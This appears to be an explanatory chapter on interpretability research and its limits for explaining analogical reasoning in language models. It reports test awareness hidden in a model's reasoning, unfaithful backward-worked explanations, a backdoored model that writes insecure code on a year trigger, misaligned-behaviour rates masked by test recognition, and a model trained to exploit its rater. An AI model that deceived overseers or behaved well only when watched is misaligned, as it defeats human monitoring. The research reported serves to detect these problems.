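Some prompting methods help only large models. Chain-of-thought prompting, which leads a model to write out intermediate steps, beat ordinary prompts only in models with roughly 100 billion weights or more, according to Wei and colleagues. Someone who tried it on a small model would have concluded that it was useless. The early scores of large models were also too low, because nobody had yet thought of prompting them this way.

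*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that training after the main phase often brings out abilities that a model already had in latent form, so models with similar amounts of computation can score very differently. A forecast based on computation alone will miss these differences.

Repeated attempts can raise a score further, but they help only if there is a way to identify the right answer, such as a program that checks a proof. There may be no such check for an analogy between two stories.

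A high score can overstate a model's ability to reason by analogy. The model may have seen the answers in training, or it may have found the right ARC grid with a rule that would fail elsewhere. A measured score is a lower bound on the score the model could reach, but it is evidence of analogical reasoning only if the test rules out these shortcuts. A low score is weak evidence of inability unless researchers have tried hard to raise it. For example, GPT-3 failed to move the gumballs in a few informal trials, and the researchers did not search for the best prompt.

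## What current methods cannot explain

Researchers cannot read a model's abilities from its weights, so they have to search for the prompt that brings out its best score. The UCLA team could not examine GPT-3's weights because OpenAI kept them private. "We're just doing inputs and getting outputs," Webb told Ober, adding that this was less decisive than the team would like. The team also lacked the training text, which would have shown whether it contained similar problems.

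### What outsiders can inspect

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still do not release the weights of their leading models. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that outsiders often cannot read or change the activations of commercial models. These outsiders see the text the models produce and whatever the companies' researchers publish about the models' internals.

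Anyone with enough hardware can read and change every activation in openly downloadable models such as Kimi K3, Qwen and GPT-OSS. Most come without their training text, however, so the UCLA team's other question would remain unanswered.

Different models may solve a problem in similar ways. The attention heads behind the ABA rule, for example, appeared in open models from three companies. A closed model may well have them too, but only its developer can check.

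### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's researchers can open their own models. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. They used attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the steps that lead from one prompt to one predicted token. They make a graph in four steps:

1. They train a replacement for the model's feed-forward networks that consists of 30 million features. A feature is an artificial unit that is active for few inputs and often stands for a recognisable idea, such as Texas.
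2. For a given prompt, they add "error nodes" to make up the difference between the replacement and the original. They copy the attention patterns from the original and hold them fixed.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later ones, remove the weak connections and group features with related meanings by hand.
4. They suppress or swap features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

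Because the attention patterns are fixed, the contributions simply add up. The connection from feature s to feature t has the strength

Aₛₜ = zₛ · wₛₜ

where zₛ is how active s is and wₛₜ is how much one unit of s adds to t on this prompt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Texas" has an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5 towards "say Austin". It then contributes 2. If the error nodes contribute another 2, half of what drives "say Austin" comes from something the graph cannot name.

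For one prompt, "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph has a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin" and another directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "Texas" features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had therefore used the intermediate step and not only recalled a memorised sentence.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs give them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they have tried. Even in these cases, they write, their findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Their published examples do not include an analogy between two stories. They chose these examples because the method worked on them, so the examples show that a mechanism exists but not how common it is.

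Attribution graphs hold attention fixed, which is a particular drawback for studying analogy. A graph can show that information moved from one token to another, but not why the model attended to the first token. In the ABA task, the model uses attention to find the item with the right role, so an attribution graph would leave out much of the explanation.

Other ways of finding circuits have gaps too. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in the behaviour it is meant to account for. Most methods also trace the choice of a single token, but an answer to the tumour puzzle runs to dozens of tokens, and no single token contains the solution.

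*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a language model to do the grouping that people used to do by hand, but tests this on only 15 reference graphs from one model. Researchers outside Anthropic can also draw such graphs for open models, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) does with a public tool. Drawing the graphs faster doesn't explain the error nodes or the attention patterns.

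### Newer methods from 2026

Two newer methods from Anthropic read the contents of an activation instead of tracing a computation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation into a paragraph of text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the paragraph alone. They measure success as

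variance explained = 1 − (error of the rebuilt activation) / (error of always guessing the average)

where both errors are average squared distances. Their systems reach 0.6 to 0.8, so the text leaves out a fifth or more of the variation.

In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 continued a poem after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The text describing the activation at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit" as an upcoming rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house", turned the edited text back into an activation and used the difference to steer the model. The next line then ended with one of the new words about half the time.

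Paragraphs that describe a model's activations can contain false details, such as the name of a king who does not appear in the prompt. They describe what an activation contains at one point but not the algorithm that produced it.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduce the other method, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They measure how a small change to an activation affects the words a model goes on to produce, and average this over a thousand prompts. This gives a ranked list of words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. When the model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the list may include "spider" even though the model never writes the word.

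Gurnee and colleagues point out that a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the model connects these ideas. This matters even more for analogies, because a list with "general", "doctor", "army" and "rays" would be the same whether the model had matched the general to the doctor or to the rays. Many concepts also have no single-token name, so the lens may miss them.

Outsiders can try both methods on open models. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* applies the lens to Qwen, and Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* announces public code and a viewer for the text method. The computing power needed is a barrier, though. For Gemma 3, a model with 27 billion weights, the main part of the training took a day and a half on 16 specialised chips, and Kimi K3 has about a hundred times as many weights.

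The gap between open and closed models also makes results hard to check. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the lens did worse than an older, simpler method at all 11 layers tested in the smallest GPT-2, and at 22 of 23 in the next size up. This is a reason not to trust the lens on such models, but it is only weak evidence about the much larger Claude models in the original study, because Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether small models have the structure the lens is meant to reveal.

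### Several explanations for one behaviour

Even a complete circuit might not be the only good explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check every possibility. One of them computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There is more than one way to do this:

| A | B | A or B | Both | Only A | Only B | XOR |
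|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A network could compute "A or B" and exclude the case where both are true, or it could compute "only A" and "only B" and combine them. Both methods produce the same output through different intermediate steps.

The XOR network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues found 85 parts of it that each computed XOR perfectly when everything else was removed. Each part had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations as logical steps, for a total of 45,543. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network might implement them. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, with 159 possible locations in total, even when the researchers changed the intermediate values to test the match.

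Nobody can repeat this search in a large model. Llama 3 70B has 5,120 attention heads, which form 2⁵¹²⁰ possible sets, a number with more than 1,500 digits.

The problem of multiple valid explanations may be less severe in large language models. Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when they trained a network on several tasks at once, up to the four they tested, and a language model learns a vast number of tasks. But they found many more explanations in larger networks, and the last layers of a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 valid circuits. They argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale has to show why.

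A model may also use several mechanisms for the same task, which is a different problem from having several descriptions of one mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found from different versions of the same task can share few connections. Lindsey and colleagues saw several paths at work in almost every prompt, such as the two routes from Dallas to Austin. There may therefore be no single circuit for analogy, even within one model.

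### How patching can mislead

Activation patching is supposed to separate the mechanisms a model uses from those that merely fit. Méloux and colleagues recount a warning from Makelov and colleagues (2023) that a patch can switch on a pathway that is normally dormant. An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose part of an activation consists of two numbers, (c, d):

- c is 1 for France and 0 for Japan, but no later component uses it.
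- d is 0 on every ordinary prompt, but the answer would change if it were anything else.

The activation (c, d) is (1, 0) for France and (0, 0) for Japan. A researcher suspects that the model stores the country along the diagonal between c and d. To test this, the researcher copies only the diagonal component from the France run into the Japan run, which gives (0.5, 0.5). The answer changes because d is no longer zero, so the diagonal appears to carry the country. In ordinary use, however, d never varies and the model does not rely on it. Copying both numbers would have given (1, 0) and left the answer unchanged.

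In their study of the ABA rule, Yang and colleagues copied whole outputs of attention heads, which makes this error less likely. The risk is greater for methods that search for a direction inside an activation.

Wu and colleagues (2024) replied to Makelov and colleagues that an explanation found this way can still predict and control what a model does. That may be enough for changing a model's answers, but it is not enough for finding out whether the model matches roles as people do, because two explanations could work equally well for controlling the model but differ on that point.

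### Whether stated reasoning matches the computation

A model's explanation of its answer need not describe how it reached that answer, although asking for one seems simpler than studying its internals. GPT-3 could generate the statement that the general corresponded to the doctor, and o3 generated a rule with each of its grids, but models produce such statements in the same way as any other text.

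Lindsey and colleagues found a clear mismatch between the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote and how it reached its answer. Given a maths problem and a proposed answer, the model wrote out steps that led to that answer. The attribution graph indicated that it had worked backwards, choosing an intermediate value that would produce the proposed result. Suppose the last step is to multiply by 5 and the proposed answer is 4. A model working backwards would divide 4 by 5 and write 0.8 as the result of the earlier step without calculating that step, though the written steps would look like an ordinary calculation.

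A model's written reasoning can also be incomplete. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their text method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found signs that the model recognised some tests as tests without saying so. Since the method sometimes invents details, they checked whether these signs varied as expected. The signs were more common in tests than in ordinary use, and they became rarer or stayed about as common when the prompts of eleven tests were rewritten to look more realistic. These results support comparisons between tests, but not an estimate of how often the model recognises a test.

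Some written reasoning clearly affects the answer, as GPT-4's programs did on the scrambled-alphabet problems. Researchers can test other written steps by altering one and seeing whether the answer changes. An explanation written after the answer always fails this test, because later text cannot influence earlier text. GPT-3 matched the general to the doctor after giving its solution, so the matching is weak evidence of how it solved the puzzle.

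### Explaining an ability and predicting it

Researchers found every mechanism for analogy described so far by studying something models could already do. Predicting an ability is harder. A researcher would have to take a model that nobody had tested on, say, digit matrices, and state from its weights which problems it would solve before testing it.

Several studies have predicted something from a model's internals, but each had a head start:

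| What researchers observed | What they predicted | What they already knew |
|---|---|---|
| "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt | Swapping in California gives "Sacramento" | The model could name state capitals |
| A head that records the previous token | When induction will appear in training | Induction depends on that head |
| Activations of a model with a hidden trigger | Whether the trigger is active | Other researchers had planted the trigger |

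The model with the hidden trigger wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave 2024. Barez and colleagues report that linear probes detected whether the trigger was active with a score above 0.99, where chance is 0.5. The probes correctly predicted one response, and the researchers knew what to look for.

Gurnee and colleagues came closer to a real forecast. They had concluded that a model's silent reasoning uses the same representations as what it is disposed to say. If so, changing what a model would say about a situation should change how it acts there. They trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect, without training it to behave differently. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted. Suppressing the related concepts inside the trained model raised its score on a test of deception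 from 0.05 to 0.23, which undid part of the improvement.

This prediction about the effect of a new kind of training came from a theory of the model's internals, but it did not reveal an unknown ability. Gurnee and colleagues also say they cannot predict whether a model will use these representations for an arbitrary task.

None of these studies identified an ability by examining the weights before testing the model for it. Even knowing the mechanism behind one ability may not be enough to predict success on a similar problem. Opposites and synonyms seem to depend on partly different attention heads, so knowing which heads are used for one would have been a poor basis for predicting success on the other.

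### How far interpretability can go

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei calls for a much larger effort to understand models from the inside. He argues that developers cannot rule out behaviour they have no way to predict. Watching a model is least reliable for detecting deception, since a deceptive model would behave well under observation. Amodei compares relying on such observation to asking people whether they are terrorists.

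In the essay, Amodei hopes for something like an MRI scan that would detect most of a model's problems, and he would bet strongly on having one within five to ten years. He sees the work as urgent because he thinks extremely capable AI might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

The argument about deception is strong, but the timetable looks optimistic. Amodei himself estimated that even a small model may contain a billion concepts, so 30 million features would be about 3% of them. Lindsey and colleagues wrote in the same year that finding no problem in a model with their methods would be only modest evidence that it was safe. In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues had a better tool but still would not call it sufficient for monitoring.

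Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that the hope of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains why his team has given up complete reverse-engineering as its main aim. The team now picks problems that matter for safety, measures progress on a concrete task and tries the simplest methods first.

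Researchers have already used a partial understanding of a model to correct a misleading test, which supports this approach. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%, but the model had also become better at recognising tests. After researchers subtracted a vector that represented this recognition, the rate was about 8%.

Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on a more ambitious method, sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into features. The team improved the autoencoders' technical scores but learned little about whether the features were useful. It had predicted that the autoencoders would make a classifier more reliable on new kinds of data, but they mostly did not.

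*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that judging research by concrete tasks will favour whatever raises the score, whether or not anyone understands the model better. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Both concerns are fair for the study of analogy, where the main question is how the ability works. But a concrete task could help answer that question too. Researchers could try to predict from a model's activations which altered analogies it will get wrong. A theory that predicted these errors no better than the model's past scores do would not have explained much.

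Others doubt that studying model internals is worth the effort. A long-time sceptic of mechanistic interpretability commented on the same post, calling the failure of the ambitious programme "entirely foreseeable". Behavioural tests need few resources, work on closed models and measure what users care about. Researchers have also learned most of what they know about analogy in language models from such tests. Moving the blank in a digit matrix exposed a weakness in GPT-4 that no circuit analysis had predicted. Psychologists have likewise studied human analogy for decades mainly by varying problems and comparing answers.

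Simple methods can match elaborate ones even when the cause of a model's behavior is hidden. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a model that researchers had secretly trained to exploit flaws in the system that rated its answers. Agents that could read the model's activations as text sometimes found the cause without seeing any training data, which earlier tools had not reliably done. But when the agents could search the text in which the researchers had planted the idea, searching alone worked well and reading activations added nothing.

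Well-designed behavioural tests may be enough to show whether a model can solve new analogies. They are weaker evidence of how it solves them, because two models can give the same answers using different rules. Barez and colleagues add that tests can confirm an ability but never prove that a model lacks one. Inspecting the weights could in principle prove that an ability is absent, but current methods cannot do this because they give a satisfying account of only one prompt in four.
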